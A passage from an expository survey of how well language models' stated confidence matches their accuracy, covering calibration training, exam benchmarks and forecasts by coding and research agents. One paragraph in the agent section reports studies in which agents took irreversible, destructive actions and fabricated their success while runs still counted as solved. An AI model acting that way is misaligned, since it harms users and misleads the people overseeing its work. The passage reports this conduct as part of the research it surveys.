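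*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) tested explanations instead of predictions. A model's explanation of its own answer was more useful for predicting its behavior than an explanation from a model of another family that had given the same answer, even when the other model was stronger. Access to the written reasoning may account for some of this advantage, but the advantage also appeared in the Gemma 3 models, which don't write out reasoning first.

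### Confidence before and after reasoning

CALIBER, the method of Finlay and colleagues, trains a model to output one confidence estimate before it reasons and another after it answers. During training, the model attempts each problem several times. The reward uses squared error to compare the first estimate with the share of attempts that succeed, and the second with the result of that attempt. It also includes a bonus for a correct answer.

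At the start of training, the researchers reward only the early confidence and the correct format. If they use all the rewards from the beginning, the early confidence soon collapses to a handful of values. Every attempt at a problem has the same target for early confidence, so when the model states similar numbers each time, the rewards hardly differ and the model learns little from them.

They trained models with 7 and 30 billion parameters on 30,000 mathematics problems with numerical answers. They then tested the late confidence on TriviaQA, SimpleQA and GPQA, a set of graduate-level multiple-choice science questions. The last column of the table gives the Brier score that a model would get by stating its overall accuracy as its confidence on every question.

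| Model | Questions | Accuracy | ECE | AUROC | Brier score | Constant |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 billion | Mathematics | 78.0% | 0.03 | 0.81 | 0.130 | 0.172 |
| 7 billion | GPQA | 38.2% | 0.09 | 0.59 | 0.246 | 0.236 |
| 7 billion | TriviaQA | 63.0% | 0.08 | 0.81 | 0.173 | 0.233 |
| 7 billion | SimpleQA | 5.0% | 0.30 | 0.67 | 0.163 | 0.048 |
| 30 billion | Mathematics | 81.7% | 0.02 | 0.80 | 0.115 | 0.150 |
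| 30 billion | GPQA | 58.0% | 0.03 | 0.73 | 0.205 | 0.244 |
| 30 billion | TriviaQA | 57.0% | 0.11 | 0.86 | 0.170 | 0.245 |
| 30 billion | SimpleQA | 4.9% | 0.40 | 0.67 | 0.214 | 0.047 |

Confidence learned on mathematics separated right from wrong answers about as well on TriviaQA as on mathematics, and it remained fairly well calibrated. On GPQA, the smaller model's confidence was slightly worse than giving every answer the same confidence. Among the methods that Finlay and colleagues compared, including RLCR, CALIBER still had the lowest ECE and Brier score on both sets. They discarded replies in the wrong format, so the scores leave out some failures.

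The researchers also swapped the two targets, so that the early confidence had to match the result of a single attempt and the late confidence the share of successes. This made little difference to the smaller model's calibration in mathematics, but it worsened both models' calibration on the other three sets. The larger model's ECE rose from 0.03 to 0.14 on GPQA and from 0.11 to 0.26 on TriviaQA.

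Finlay and colleagues suggest that stating its confidence early makes the model estimate how likely it is to solve a question of this subject and difficulty before it follows a particular line of reasoning. They have not tested this explanation directly. On the unfamiliar sets, the smaller model's confidence rose by an average of 5 points from the early statement to the late one when its answer was right, and fell by 4 points when it was wrong.

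SimpleQA and TriviaQA both ask for facts, but SimpleQA is a harder test because the models get only about 5% of its questions right. They learned what confidence to state on problems that they came to solve about 80% of the time, and they still answer most TriviaQA questions correctly. Nothing in their training would have taught them to expect to fail as often as they do on SimpleQA. An ECE of 0.30 at 5% accuracy is what a model would get if it stated about 35% confidence on average and was overconfident throughout.

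Comparing methods on SimpleQA is also difficult because so few answers are right. With the larger model, a method that trains a single late confidence on a mixture of both targets had a better Brier score than CALIBER (0.193 against 0.214) but a lower AUROC (0.60 against 0.67).

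## How current models do on exam questions

Most of the models in the experiments so far were small, and researchers had often trained them to judge their own answers. Users of a commercial model can usually only ask it to state its confidence as a number. Two studies published in 2026 and the leaderboard of a very hard exam show how reliable that number is on questions with known answers.

### A private test of 200 questions

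ConfidenceBench, the test by ffrench-Constant and colleagues, has 50 four-choice questions in each of four categories. The spatial questions describe objects that someone moves around, such as a marble in a mug with a hole in it. The mathematics questions need several exact steps, for example multiplying the third decimal digit of √867 by √456 and rounding the result. Word-lookup questions ask for a particular word in a well-known book. "Unknowable" questions ask about things that only a witness would know, such as the color of a certain kiosk in Madrid on 1 April 2026. ffrench-Constant wrote all the questions by hand and keeps them private so that they don't enter training data.

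The prompt instructed models to give an answer and a whole-number confidence from 0 to 100, with 100 defined as certain, 50 as a coin flip and 25 as a random guess. Fifteen models answered every question three times. The skill score in the last column compares each model's Brier score with the score it would have got by stating its own overall accuracy as its confidence on every question.

| | Accuracy | Brier score | ECE | Skill score |
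|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.0% | 0.103 | 0.069 | 0.44 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 82.7% | 0.103 | 0.086 | 0.28 |
| Human tester | 70.5% | 0.105 | 0.053 | 0.50 |
| GPT-5 Standard | 76.6% | 0.117 | 0.067 | 0.35 |
| GPT-5 High | 75.8% | 0.121 | 0.076 | 0.34 |
| GPT-5 Mini | 72.1% | 0.131 | 0.091 | 0.35 |
| GPT-5 Nano | 70.5% | 0.133 | 0.083 | 0.36 |
| GPT-5 Low | 74.9% | 0.141 | 0.078 | 0.25 |
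| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 69.0% | 0.145 | 0.096 | 0.32 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 74.5% | 0.149 | 0.141 | 0.22 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 70.8% | 0.183 | 0.110 | 0.11 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 67.3% | 0.191 | 0.124 | 0.13 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 69.4% | 0.213 | 0.198 | 0.00 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 60.6% | 0.227 | 0.188 | 0.05 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 57.8% | 0.251 | 0.169 | −0.03 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 55.3% | 0.367 | 0.344 | −0.48 |

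ffrench-Constant and colleagues treat the Brier score as a measure of calibration, but it also depends on accuracy and discrimination. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview have the same Brier score, although Gemini answered more questions correctly and so had an easier baseline to beat. The skill scores show that Claude's confidence was considerably more informative. By ECE, GPT-5 Standard was as well calibrated as Claude Opus 4.6. With 200 answers in ten bins, chance alone would give even a perfectly calibrated model an ECE of roughly 0.05, so the best models may have had little real miscalibration on this test.

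Five of the 15 models scored worse than 0.1875, the score a program would get by guessing at random and always stating 25%. But this is a misleadingly harsh comparison. Claude Opus 4.1, one of the five, got 67% of its answers right, and its score of 0.191 is better than the 0.220 it would have got by always stating 67%. Only Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite scored much worse than it would have by always stating its own accuracy. Nearly all its confidences were either close to 25% or above 80%, and they were only weakly related to whether its answers were right.

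The human tester was one volunteer, who had internet access and one minute per question. The volunteer had the best ECE and skill score. The two leading models had better Brier scores, but the difference of 0.002 is smaller than the variation between runs of the same model. One volunteer's results are also weak evidence of how well people in general would do.

The better models were underconfident on the unknowable questions. They tended to state 25% but picked the right option far more often than that. They seem to have treated their answers as random guesses, and the prompt may have encouraged this by giving 25 as the number for a random guess. But a model with no record of the kiosk may still have information about which colors are common, and the right option may look more natural than three invented ones. (The options can't have been too revealing, since the human tester got only 28%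 of these questions right.) If a model's best guesses are right 45% of the time, stating 25% instead of 45% adds 0.04 to its expected squared error.

Claude Opus 4.6 was underconfident in all four categories. FutureSearch, which tests AI systems on forecasting, also found signs that the model was too cautious.

### Why hard tests make models look overconfident

Whether a model looks overconfident depends heavily on the difficulty of the test. In *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026) gave six sets of questions to 11 models from 2024 and 2025. On average, the models stated 88% confidence and were right 79% of the time. But they were underconfident on science trivia and on reading questions from the SAT, an American college entrance exam, while most models were overconfident on logic puzzles from the LSAT, the exam for law schools. The average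 gap of nine points therefore depends on the mix of questions.

The same puzzles can be hard for one model and easy for another. Llama 3.1 8B solved 34% of the LSAT puzzles, and its stated confidence averaged 89%. OpenAI's o3 solved 97%, and its stated confidence averaged 82%. Psychologists have long known that people also tend to be overconfident on hard questions and underconfident on easy ones, and they call this the *hard-easy effect*.

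Michael and colleagues designed the *LifeEval* test to vary the difficulty without changing the kind of question. The prompt gives an American's sex and an age they have reached. The model guesses the age at which the person will die, then states the probability that its guess is within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years of the truth. American life tables give the actual probability for any guess, so an evaluator can compare *q* directly with *p*, which is rarely possible.

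Average confidence rose much less than the true probability as the allowed error increased. When the guess had to be within one year, average confidence was 34% and the true probability was 10%. When it had to be within 20 years, confidence was 81% and the true probability was 92%.

One explanation is compression, where a model can tell hard questions from easy ones but gives confidence scores in too narrow a range. A line through these two averages crosses perfect calibration at about 66%, with overconfidence below that and underconfidence above it. Recalibrating the scores on graded answers can correct compression by widening their range.

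Even a perfectly calibrated model will appear overconfident on hard questions and underconfident on easy ones if it can't tell them apart. Suppose a model has a 90% chance of answering correctly on half the questions in a test and a 50% chance on the other half, but doesn't know which are which. Its calibrated confidence is 70% on every question. An evaluator who sorts the questions by difficulty will find the model 20 points overconfident on the hard half and 20 points underconfident on the easy half. Recalibration would change nothing, because 70% is already correct given the information the model has.

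The size of this effect follows from the correlation *ρ* between *q* and *p*. If a model is calibrated, the average of *p* at each level of confidence is *q*, so the covariance of *q* and *p* equals the variance of *q*. The slope of a line that predicts *q* from *p* is then

Var(*q*) / Var(*p*) = *ρ*².

When *p* falls by 10 points, average confidence falls by only 10*ρ*² points, so overconfidence rises by the remaining 10(1 − *ρ*²). Michael and colleagues measured how much overconfidence rises per point of difficulty on LifeEval, where they defined difficulty as the chance that the best possible guess would be wrong. A slope of 0 means that confidence falls by as much as difficulty rises, and a slope of 1 means that confidence doesn't change. The table compares the measured slopes with 1 − *ρ*².

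| Average on LifeEval | Five reasoning models | Six other models |
|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | 53.5% | 66.5% |
| True probability | 54.2% | 52.8% |
| ECE | 0.04 | 0.15 |
| Correlation of confidence with probability | 0.94 | 0.48 |
| Measured slope | 0.17 | 0.73 |
| Slope expected from a calibrated model | 0.12 | 0.77 |

The measured slopes are close to what noise alone would produce, although the comparison is rough because it uses averages over several models. Noise does not explain why the models without reasoning overstated their confidence by an average of 14 points. For Llama 3.1 70B, the gap between average confidence and average probability is 18.5 points and the ECE is also 0.185, so its confidence was too high throughout.

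Noise is also a poor explanation for the hard-easy effect on LifeEval, because the prompt tells the model how close the guess must be. Claude Haiku 3 had a slope of 0.996, so its confidence hardly depended on whether the guess had to be within one year or within 20. On an ordinary exam, by contrast, a question's difficulty is often hidden, which makes some hard-easy effect unavoidable.

Some of the reasoning models may have done well because they had memorized the life tables. Michael and colleagues had another model check the written reasoning for table values, and it found strong evidence of them in about 71% of the responses from DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. But it found such evidence in only one of Claude Sonnet 3.7's 751 responses, and Claude still had an ECE of 0.04, so memorization can't be the whole explanation.

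### Humanity's Last Exam

*Humanity's Last Exam* (HLE) is a set of expert-level questions in dozens of subjects, from mathematics to the humanities. Phan, Gatti and colleagues (2025) released it with 3,000 questions in a paper of the same name, and its organizers later cut it to 2,500. About a quarter are multiple choice, and the rest need a short answer. Models are prompted to give an explanation, an answer and a confidence between 0% and 100%, in that order (a UK government guide to HLE reproduces the prompt). Another model compares the answer with the official one.

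Reliability is the average squared gap between confidence and accuracy. The exam's results include its square root, called the *root-mean-square calibration error*. In the example of 100 graded answers, this error is √0.022, or about 15 points, while the ECE is 14 points.

The calibration error is at least as large as the difference between average confidence and accuracy, so a model's average stated confidence can't be higher than its accuracy plus its calibration error. The Brier score can't be lower than the square of the calibration error. The table applies both limits to results that Wikipedia's article *Humanity's Last Exam* took from the official leaderboard in May 2026.

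| Model | Accuracy | Calibration error | Highest possible average confidence | Lowest possible Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 46% | 51 | 97% | 0.26 |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | 44% | 38 | 82% | 0.14 |
| Muse Spark | 41% | 50 | 91% | 0.25 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 36% | 47 | 83% | 0.22 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 24% | 67 | 91% | 0.45 |
| GLM 4.5 | 8% | 79 | 87% | 0.62 |
| Mistral Medium 3 | 5% | 77 | 82% | 0.59 |
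| Nova Pro | 4% | 80 | 84% | 0.64 |

Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview shared the best score on ConfidenceBench, where it answered 83% of the questions correctly. On another test it answered only 46% correctly, and it would have got a better Brier score by stating 50% confidence on every question. The Brier score penalizes high confidence much more on a hard test, because more of the answers are wrong.

When *Humanity's Last Exam* came out, the models had calibration errors above 80 points and accuracy below 10%. In April 2025, Han noted in *How Calibrated Are OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini?* that those two models had much lower errors than their predecessors. On Scale AI's August 2025 leaderboard for the exam, errors ranged from 34 to 89 points. The most accurate model had 25% accuracy and an error of 50 points.

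Much of the later improvement could come from accuracy alone. A model that stated 84% on every question would have an error of 80 points at 4% accuracy and 38 points at 46% accuracy, without having learned anything about when it is wrong. One clear exception is the runner-up on Scale Labs' *Humanity's Last Exam* leaderboard of autumn 2026, which has 46.5% accuracy and an error of only 20 points. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview has more than twice that error at the same accuracy, and the leaderboard's most accurate entry has an error of 39 points at 54.8% accuracy. The runner-up's average confidence can't have been above 67%.

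The way the organizers chose the questions also made early models look overconfident. They considered a question only if several leading models got it wrong or, for multiple choice, did no better than chance. Suppose a perfectly calibrated model answers 1,000 questions at 70% confidence and gets 700 right. On an exam made from the other 300, it would have 70% confidence and no right answers. Some of the gap between confidence and accuracy in the original results comes from this filter, though Scale AI describes those results as strong evidence of confabulation. Later models weren't used to filter the questions, but they may share some of the earlier models' mistakes.

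Errors in the official answers have a similar effect, because a model that is confident and right is then marked wrong. An investigation by the research group FutureHouse suggested that around 30% of the answers to text-only chemistry and biology questions could be incorrect, according to an earlier version of Wikipedia's *Humanity's Last Exam*. Those subjects make up less than a fifth of the exam. If the mistakes are spread evenly over the levels of confidence, they can explain only about 5 points of calibration error.

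The Center for AI Safety, which created the exam with Scale, uses this calibration error as one of six measures in an index of risky behavior (*AI Safety Newsletter #66*). A model can therefore appear safer on that measure by answering more questions correctly while remaining just as confident in its wrong answers. Also reporting the average confidence on wrong answers would reveal this.

### What has been published about the newest models

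For some of the newest models, the public results include accuracy but no calibration error, so they can't show whether the models' confidence has become better calibrated. Scale Labs lists Claude Sonnet 5.5 at 46.1% on HLE without a calibration error. Its October 2026 overview ranks models by accuracy on HLE-Diamond, a refined set of 1,000 questions from the exam, with Gemini 4 Argon at 53.2%.

Developers also test confidence indirectly in the *system cards* they publish with new models. In September 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Mythos 5.1 declined to answer factual questions less often than Mythos 5. It gave more right answers and more wrong ones, and its net score was slightly lower. If the net score is right answers minus wrong ones, the additional answers were right slightly less than half the time. This is evidence about when the model chooses to answer, but it covers only one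 threshold, so it doesn't show whether the model would have stated 45% or 90% confidence in the additional answers.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8 lists overconfidence under diligence, alongside lazy investigation and uncritical reporting of flawed results. This kind of overconfidence is a fault in how a model does its work, and a model could have it and still get a low Brier score on exam questions.

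### Model size, reasoning and newer versions

ffrench-Constant and colleagues conclude that larger models are better calibrated, but this is only partly true once accuracy is taken into account. Each Claude Opus model had a better skill score than the Sonnet model they compare it with. In the GPT-5 family, however, Nano and Mini had about the same skill score as the much larger Standard model, so the larger model's better Brier score came from its accuracy. (Nano also refused 19% of the questions, and refusals count as random guesses at 25% confidence.) On LifeEval, Llama 3.1 70B had a higher ECE than Llama 3.1 8B.

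The evidence that reasoning helps is stronger. On LifeEval, the reasoning models had a quarter of the calibration error of the others, although they were also mostly newer and more capable. GPT-5 Low, Standard and High allow a fairer comparison, because they are the same model with different amounts of reasoning. The Brier score improved from 0.141 at Low to 0.117 at Standard. It was slightly worse at High, but by less than the variation between runs. Some reasoning seems to help, but there is no sign that adding more always does.

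Reasoning does not prevent every kind of overconfidence. Michael and colleagues also showed models answers, about half of them false, and told the models that the answers were their own. Claude Sonnet 4 reported 96% confidence in these answers on average, while o3 reported 54%. Claude Sonnet 4's overconfidence may be an extreme case of the ownership effect that Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues found.

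Newer versions of the same product scored consistently better on ConfidenceBench. The skill score rose from 0.13 to 0.22 to 0.44 over three versions of Claude Opus, and from −0.03 to 0.11 to 0.32 over three versions of Claude Sonnet. Gemini Pro went from 0.00 to 0.28. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, one of the newest models, scored worst, but it is a small, cheap model and the test included no earlier version of it. Users who switch to a newer model in a cheaper line therefore can't assume its confidence will be as good.

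### What multiple-choice questions leave out

A list of options helps a model answer a question. If the model calculates 48 and the options are 36, 42, 54 and 60, the list shows that it made a mistake. On an open question it would answer 48, perhaps with high confidence. Because one of the options is guaranteed to be right, a model can also reach the correct answer by ruling out the others.

Four-option questions also don't test the lower part of the confidence scale. The most likely of four options has at least a 25% chance of being right, so a model that picks it never needs to state less. ConfidenceBench therefore can't show whether a model would state 2% confidence when it has a 2% chance of being right. On HLE, where most questions have no options, models of early 2025 would have had to state less than 10% confidence on average to be calibrated, but they stated far more.

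Even HLE asks for only one short answer at a time, and each question has a known answer. A model that can judge such an answer after writing it may still be unable to predict whether it will finish a long task, where an early mistake can affect every later step.

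## Agent tasks and open problems

An *agent* is a language model that works through a task in many steps, using tools such as web search or a program that runs code. People who give an agent a task want to know how likely it is to succeed, both before they pay for the work and while the agent is doing it. Squared error can score both estimates, but someone has to define success first, and results are slow and costly to collect.

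### What counts as success

Confidence is harder to interpret on agent tasks than on exam questions, because whether an agent fixes a bug depends on how long it may work, which tools it has and who checks the result. A stated 70% chance of success means little unless these conditions are specified. In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025) specify most of them in the prompt. After each tool call, they tell the agent how many of its 70 calls it has used and ask for the chance that it will fix the bug with the calls that remain. Tests then determine whether it succeeded.

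The budget matters because agents misjudge how much they will need. Lin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *BAGEN*, count a run as a failure if it exceeds its budget, which is 2,500 tokens for a box-pushing puzzle. They replayed recorded runs to five leading models and asked after each step how much more the agent would use. In all 20 combinations of model and environment, the models guessed too low more often than too high. An agent that underestimates how much it will need will also overestimate its chance of finishing within the budget, even if it judges its skill correctly.

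A run can also pass the final check without doing what the user wanted. *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (2026) describes runs that counted as solved although the agent had taken irreversible, destructive actions, and agents that fabricated their success. If such runs get the label 1, an agent can be perfectly calibrated about passing the check and still mislead its user. An evaluator who cares about such damage should count it as failure.

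An agent's probability of success changes with each step of a run. Its confidence after a step should match the probability that the whole run succeeds, given everything up to that step. *Proper Scoring Rules for Agentic Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) recommends scoring the confidence at every step against the final result. Averaging a run's confidences before scoring them would hide errors, because a run that goes from 90% to 10% has the same average as one that stays at 50%. For runs cut off early, the method uses the probability that they would have succeeded if they had continued.

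A calibrated agent's average confidence over many runs should be the same at the last step as at the first, because calibrated forecasts made with more information must average out to those made with less. A steady rise or fall in the average is therefore a sign of miscalibration, and an evaluator can detect it without looking at individual runs.

### Forecasts that get worse during a task

Barkan and colleagues ran three experiments, and the models were overconfident in all of them. In the simplest, models from the GPT, Llama and Claude families read 1,140 short Python tasks and stated their chance of solving each one. The researchers switched off reasoning, because a reasoning model could have solved the task before stating its confidence. Every model overestimated its success rate, but most gave higher confidence to the tasks they could solve than to those they couldn't. More capable Claude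 models were less overconfident than weaker ones, but the Llama and GPT models showed no such trend.

Another experiment tested whether models act on their confidence and learn from their results. The model received nine contract offers, one after another, with all earlier contracts and their results kept in the prompt. Each contract paid $1 for a correct program and cost $1 for an incorrect one, and the model could decline. Half the contracts were for tasks it could solve, so accepting everything earned nothing on average. A model that predicted its success perfectly would have earned an average of 50 cents per offer.

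GPT-4.1 hardly changed its behavior over the nine contracts, and its average profit stayed near zero. Claude 3.5 Sonnet learned to accept only about half of them, and its profit rose. It became more cautious overall, which let it benefit from its existing ability to rank the tasks by how likely it was to solve them. That ability did not improve, as measured by AUROC. Every model still predicted that it would succeed more than half the time, despite a record of failing on half the contracts. The solvable tasks were probably easier than usual to tell from the unsolvable ones, because the researchers used only tasks that every model they had tested solved or every model failed.

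Barkan and colleagues also asked whether the decisions made sense given the stated probabilities. For each level of earnings, they looked for the confidence threshold that best separated accepted contracts from declined ones, and these thresholds reproduced nearly all of every model's decisions. A threshold also reveals how much a model dislikes losing money. Suppose a model with earnings of *w* dollars accepts when its confidence is above *t*, and let *u*(*w*) be the value it places on those earnings. At the threshold, accepting and declining are equally good, so

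*t* · *u*(*w* + 1) + (1 − *t*) · *u*(*w* − 1) = *u*(*w*).

At a threshold of *t*, losing a dollar must then matter *t*/(1 − *t*) times as much as gaining one. At 50% the two matter equally, and at 70% the loss matters 2.3 times as much. All the models were risk averse in this sense.

The poor results came mainly from inflated probabilities. If a model accepts a contract that it rates at 80% and the true chance is 40%, it loses 20 cents on average, even though accepting would be reasonable if the 80% were correct. Barkan and colleagues cite the higher value each model placed on higher earnings as further evidence of rationality. But the equation guarantees this result for any threshold between 0 and 1, so the evidence for rationality comes from the consistency of the thresholds. The reply format may have contributed to that consistency, because the model wrote its probability immediately before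 its decision. An agent that isn't asked for a probability might decide differently.

The last experiment used SWE-bench Verified, a set of real bug reports from software projects. Ten OpenAI and Claude models worked on 499 of them and stated their confidence after every tool call. Most models' forecasts did not improve as the agents learned more about each task, contrary to what the researchers expected. All the Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident on average, and only GPT-4o, the weakest model in this experiment, became substantially less overconfident. Only four of the ten models separated successes from failures significantly better after finishing than after the first step.

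For the Sonnet models, AUROC first rose and then fell below its starting value. Their confidence initially rose faster on tasks they went on to solve than on tasks they would fail, but it kept rising on the latter until the gap closed again. Confidence probably kept rising on these tasks because an agent working toward a wrong fix still completes steps, and each one looks like progress. Several Sonnet models did much better when the researchers asked them to reflect on their finished work. Models that reasoned before each step were no better than the others at calibration or at predicting which tasks they would solve.

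### Looking for bugs in a finished solution

A user can also ask a separate agent, rather than the one doing the work, to inspect the task or the result and estimate the chance of success. *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (Kaddour, Patel and colleagues, 2026) tested this on 100 tasks from SWE-bench Pro, a harder set in which a typical solution changes about 107 lines in four files. The agent that wrote the code and the agents that estimated its chance of success all used the same model. One agent gave its estimate before the work began and could read the existing code but not run it. A second gave its estimate afterward and could also read the proposed change. A third was told to search the change for bugs before giving its estimate.

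| Model and share of tasks solved | Estimate | Average | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 Codex, 35% | Before | 70% | 0.33 | 0.62 |
| | After | 73% | 0.40 | 0.58 |
| | After a search for bugs | 61% | 0.31 | 0.55 |
| Gemini 3 Pro, 22% | Before | 99% | 0.77 | 0.53 |
| | After | 77% | 0.65 | 0.51 |
| | After a search for bugs | 62% | 0.51 | 0.57 |
| Claude Opus 4.5, 27% | Before | 64% | 0.34 | 0.64 |
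| | After | 61% | 0.36 | 0.55 |
| | After a search for bugs | 47% | 0.26 | 0.64 |

All nine Brier scores are worse than 0.25, the score for always stating 50%. After the work, Gemini 3 Pro had the widest gap between its average estimate, 77%, and the share of tasks it had solved, 22%. Its estimates before the work were even higher, and their Brier score of 0.77 is almost the same as it would have got by stating 100% every time.

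For all three models, AUROC was slightly higher before the work than in the ordinary review afterward, even though the reviewer had more information. Kaddour and colleagues suggest that a plausible-looking solution distracts the reviewer from the difficulty of the task. But each difference is well within the margin of error. With 35 successes, the 95% interval for GPT-5.2 Codex runs from 0.50 to 0.75 before the work and from 0.46 to 0.70 afterward. The reviewers also couldn't run the code, so the results may underestimate reviewers that can.

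Searching for bugs lowered every model's average estimate. In one case, a small change meant to make a book catalogue show an extra identifier failed the tests. The ordinary reviewer had given it an 85% chance of being correct. The reviewer that looked for bugs found that another part of the program would still leave the identifier out, and gave the change a 25% chance.

The method was less discerning for GPT-5.2 Codex than this example suggests. That model's estimates fell by 11 points on successful tasks and 12 points on failed ones, so the search lowered its confidence about equally in both cases. Recalibrating the ordinary reviews gave better calibration, with an ECE of 0.01 compared with 0.30 for the bug search. But the recalibrated estimates, with an AUROC of 0.58, are close to 35% on nearly every task and so barely distinguish successes from failures. For the other two models, estimates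 fell more on failed tasks than on successful ones, by 18 points against 5 for Gemini and 16 against 8 for Claude. This suggests that the search found real problems, but neither difference is statistically significant. The search also cost about twice as much as an ordinary review, at 52 cents per task instead of 23.

Kaddour and colleagues also asked for estimates a quarter, half and three quarters of the way through each run. Claude Opus 4.5's average fell from 58% to 37% and then to 17%. It solved 27% of the tasks, so calibrated estimates would have averaged 27% each time. The decline gave a user very little information, because the averages for runs that would succeed and runs that would fail stayed within 5 percentage points of each other.

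In the experiment by Barkan and colleagues, the Sonnet models became more confident as they worked. The two studies used different models and tasks, but their results may also differ because of how they asked about confidence. Barkan and colleagues asked the agent about its own work in the same conversation, while Kaddour and colleagues had a separate agent read the record and told it to look for signs of confusion. Models tend to rate an answer more highly when it appears as their own. For instance, GPT-5.2 Codex rated its own solutions 23 points higher than Gemini's, though Gemini also rated GPT's solutions higher than its own.

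Asking several models did not solve the problem either. On 87% of the tasks, all three models made the same prediction of success or failure before the work began, but only 13% of these shared predictions were correct.

### Forecasts for open conjectures

Tests written in advance can settle whether a software task succeeded, but an open research problem has no reference solution, and nobody knows whether a solution is within reach. *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?* tests a model on such problems. In August 2026, the researchers had ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra choose 100 unsolved conjectures from geometric analysis. Each had to be one that the model gave itself at least a 50% chance of settling, by proof or disproof, within one or two focused sessions. The model gave each conjecture a probability, then worked on them until 1 September using literature searches, calculations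 and parallel copies of itself.

The researchers removed 13 problems before scoring the forecasts. Eight had already been solved, two of them by the model while it was making the list, and five had faulty statements. One of the faulty statements was about an equation with a parameter *a*, and the model found a counterexample at *a* = 0, where the equation holds for every function and so imposes no condition. This disproved the conjecture as written but not the one mathematicians care about. The model solved nine of the remaining 87 problems, with proofs checked by the program Lean. Several of these proofs assume some geometric facts because Lean's library doesn't contain them yet.

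| Stated probability | Problems | Average forecast | Solved | Share solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50–59% | 42 | 52.5% | 2 | 5% |
| 60–69% | 19 | 62.1% | 1 | 5% |
| 70–79% | 17 | 72.4% | 3 | 18% |
| 80–89% | 8 | 82.5% | 3 | 38% |
| 90–99% | 1 | 90% | 0 | 0% |

The model's forecasts averaged 0.617, which implies about 54 solved problems, but it solved nine, a share of 0.103. Its Brier score was 0.351. A constant forecast of 50% would have scored 0.25, and a constant forecast of the true rate, 10.3%, would have scored about 0.093. In Murphy's decomposition, reliability is 0.267 and resolution is only 0.010, so nearly all of the excess error comes from forecasts that were too high. Replacing each forecast with the observed share solved in its band would have lowered the score to 0.083, only slightly better than always forecasting 10.3%.

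The model's forecasts had an AUROC of 0.714, so they ranked the problems better than chance. But there were only nine successes, and five came from two groups of closely related problems. When the researchers resampled whole groups to account for this, the 95% interval for AUROC ran from 0.41 to 0.91, which includes the chance level of 0.5. The ranking is also uninformative for the better-known half of the list, where the model solved only one problem, to which it had assigned a 50% chance of success.

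Some of the overconfidence could come from the request. The model had to find 100 problems it rated at 50% or more, and if it thought only 30 qualified, it would have had to overstate its confidence in the other 70 to comply. Nearly half the forecasts were between 50% and 59%, which fits this explanation, but it doesn't explain the higher forecasts. On the 26 problems the model rated at 70% or more, it expected to succeed 76% of the time and succeeded 23%.

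Testing a model only on problems that it rated highly is still a fair test of calibration, because a calibrated model's 70% forecasts come true 70% of the time whether or not the test includes its 20% forecasts. However, nobody can tell from this list whether the model would give a suitably low probability to a famous conjecture that it has almost no chance of proving. Leaving out the low forecasts also makes ranking harder, because problems that the model rates as hopeless are probably the easiest to tell from promising ones.

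The most serious limitation is that the budget was not fixed, and the study doesn't specify how many attempts or tokens each problem received. If the model worked longer on problems it rated highly, the extra effort could have produced some of the extra successes and made the ranking look better than it was. The forecasts also covered only one or two sessions, while the work continued for almost three weeks. If some problems received more than two sessions, the model had more chances than its forecasts assumed and still solved far fewer problems than it expected.

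When the model failed, it had often mistaken a promising reduction for a proof. It gave 85% to a conjecture about a surface called the critical hyperbolic catenoid and showed that the conjecture follows if two expressions have the right sign, but it couldn't prove that they do. A forecast made before the work starts may reflect how easily the model can identify an approach, and not account enough for the chance that the last step is as hard as the original problem.

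### Telling hard tasks from failing attempts

A forecast during a run can be accurate because it reflects how hard the task is or because it reflects signs that this attempt is going badly. AUROC usually doesn't separate the two. Esfandyaridoulabi, Arkoh and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction*, give an example in which an agent attempts two bug reports ten times each, fixing one bug nine times and the other once. A predictor that states 90% for every attempt at the easy bug and 10% for every attempt at the hard one has an AUROC of 0.90 over the 20 runs, but only 0.5 among attempts at the same bug.

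When AUROC is computed over many tasks, almost every comparison between a success and a failure involves two different tasks. Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues found this for more than 99.93% of the comparisons in the collections of runs they examined. A predictor that used only each task's difficulty reached an AUROC of up to 0.945. When they compared only attempts at the same task by the same model, existing predictors scored between 0.50 and 0.55 early in the run.

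A predictor that only separates hard tasks from easy ones is still useful to a user choosing which tasks to delegate. Deciding whether to stop a particular run requires predicting how that attempt differs from others at the same task. Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues estimate that stopping runs early becomes worthwhile only once the same-task AUROC reaches about 0.84 to 0.93. At a fixed budget, choosing where to spend computation worked better than stopping runs.

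Lin and colleagues are more optimistic about stopping early. Ending a run as soon as the model declared the task impossible saved between 28% and 64% of the tokens in failed runs and lowered the success rate by only 1.6 to 4.2 points. These savings don't show whether the same tokens would have achieved more elsewhere. The warnings also tended to come late. In failed runs, the model still judged the task feasible in more than 70% of its forecasts after the agent had used 60% of its budget.

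In web research, the evidence can arrive abruptly. Li, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Last Step Matters*, had five open-weight models search for hard-to-find facts and state their confidence at every step. At the last step, confidence separated right answers from wrong ones well, with an average AUROC of 0.85. Halfway through, the AUROC was no more than 0.60, and none of the measures based on token probabilities did better. Combining several measures didn't help.

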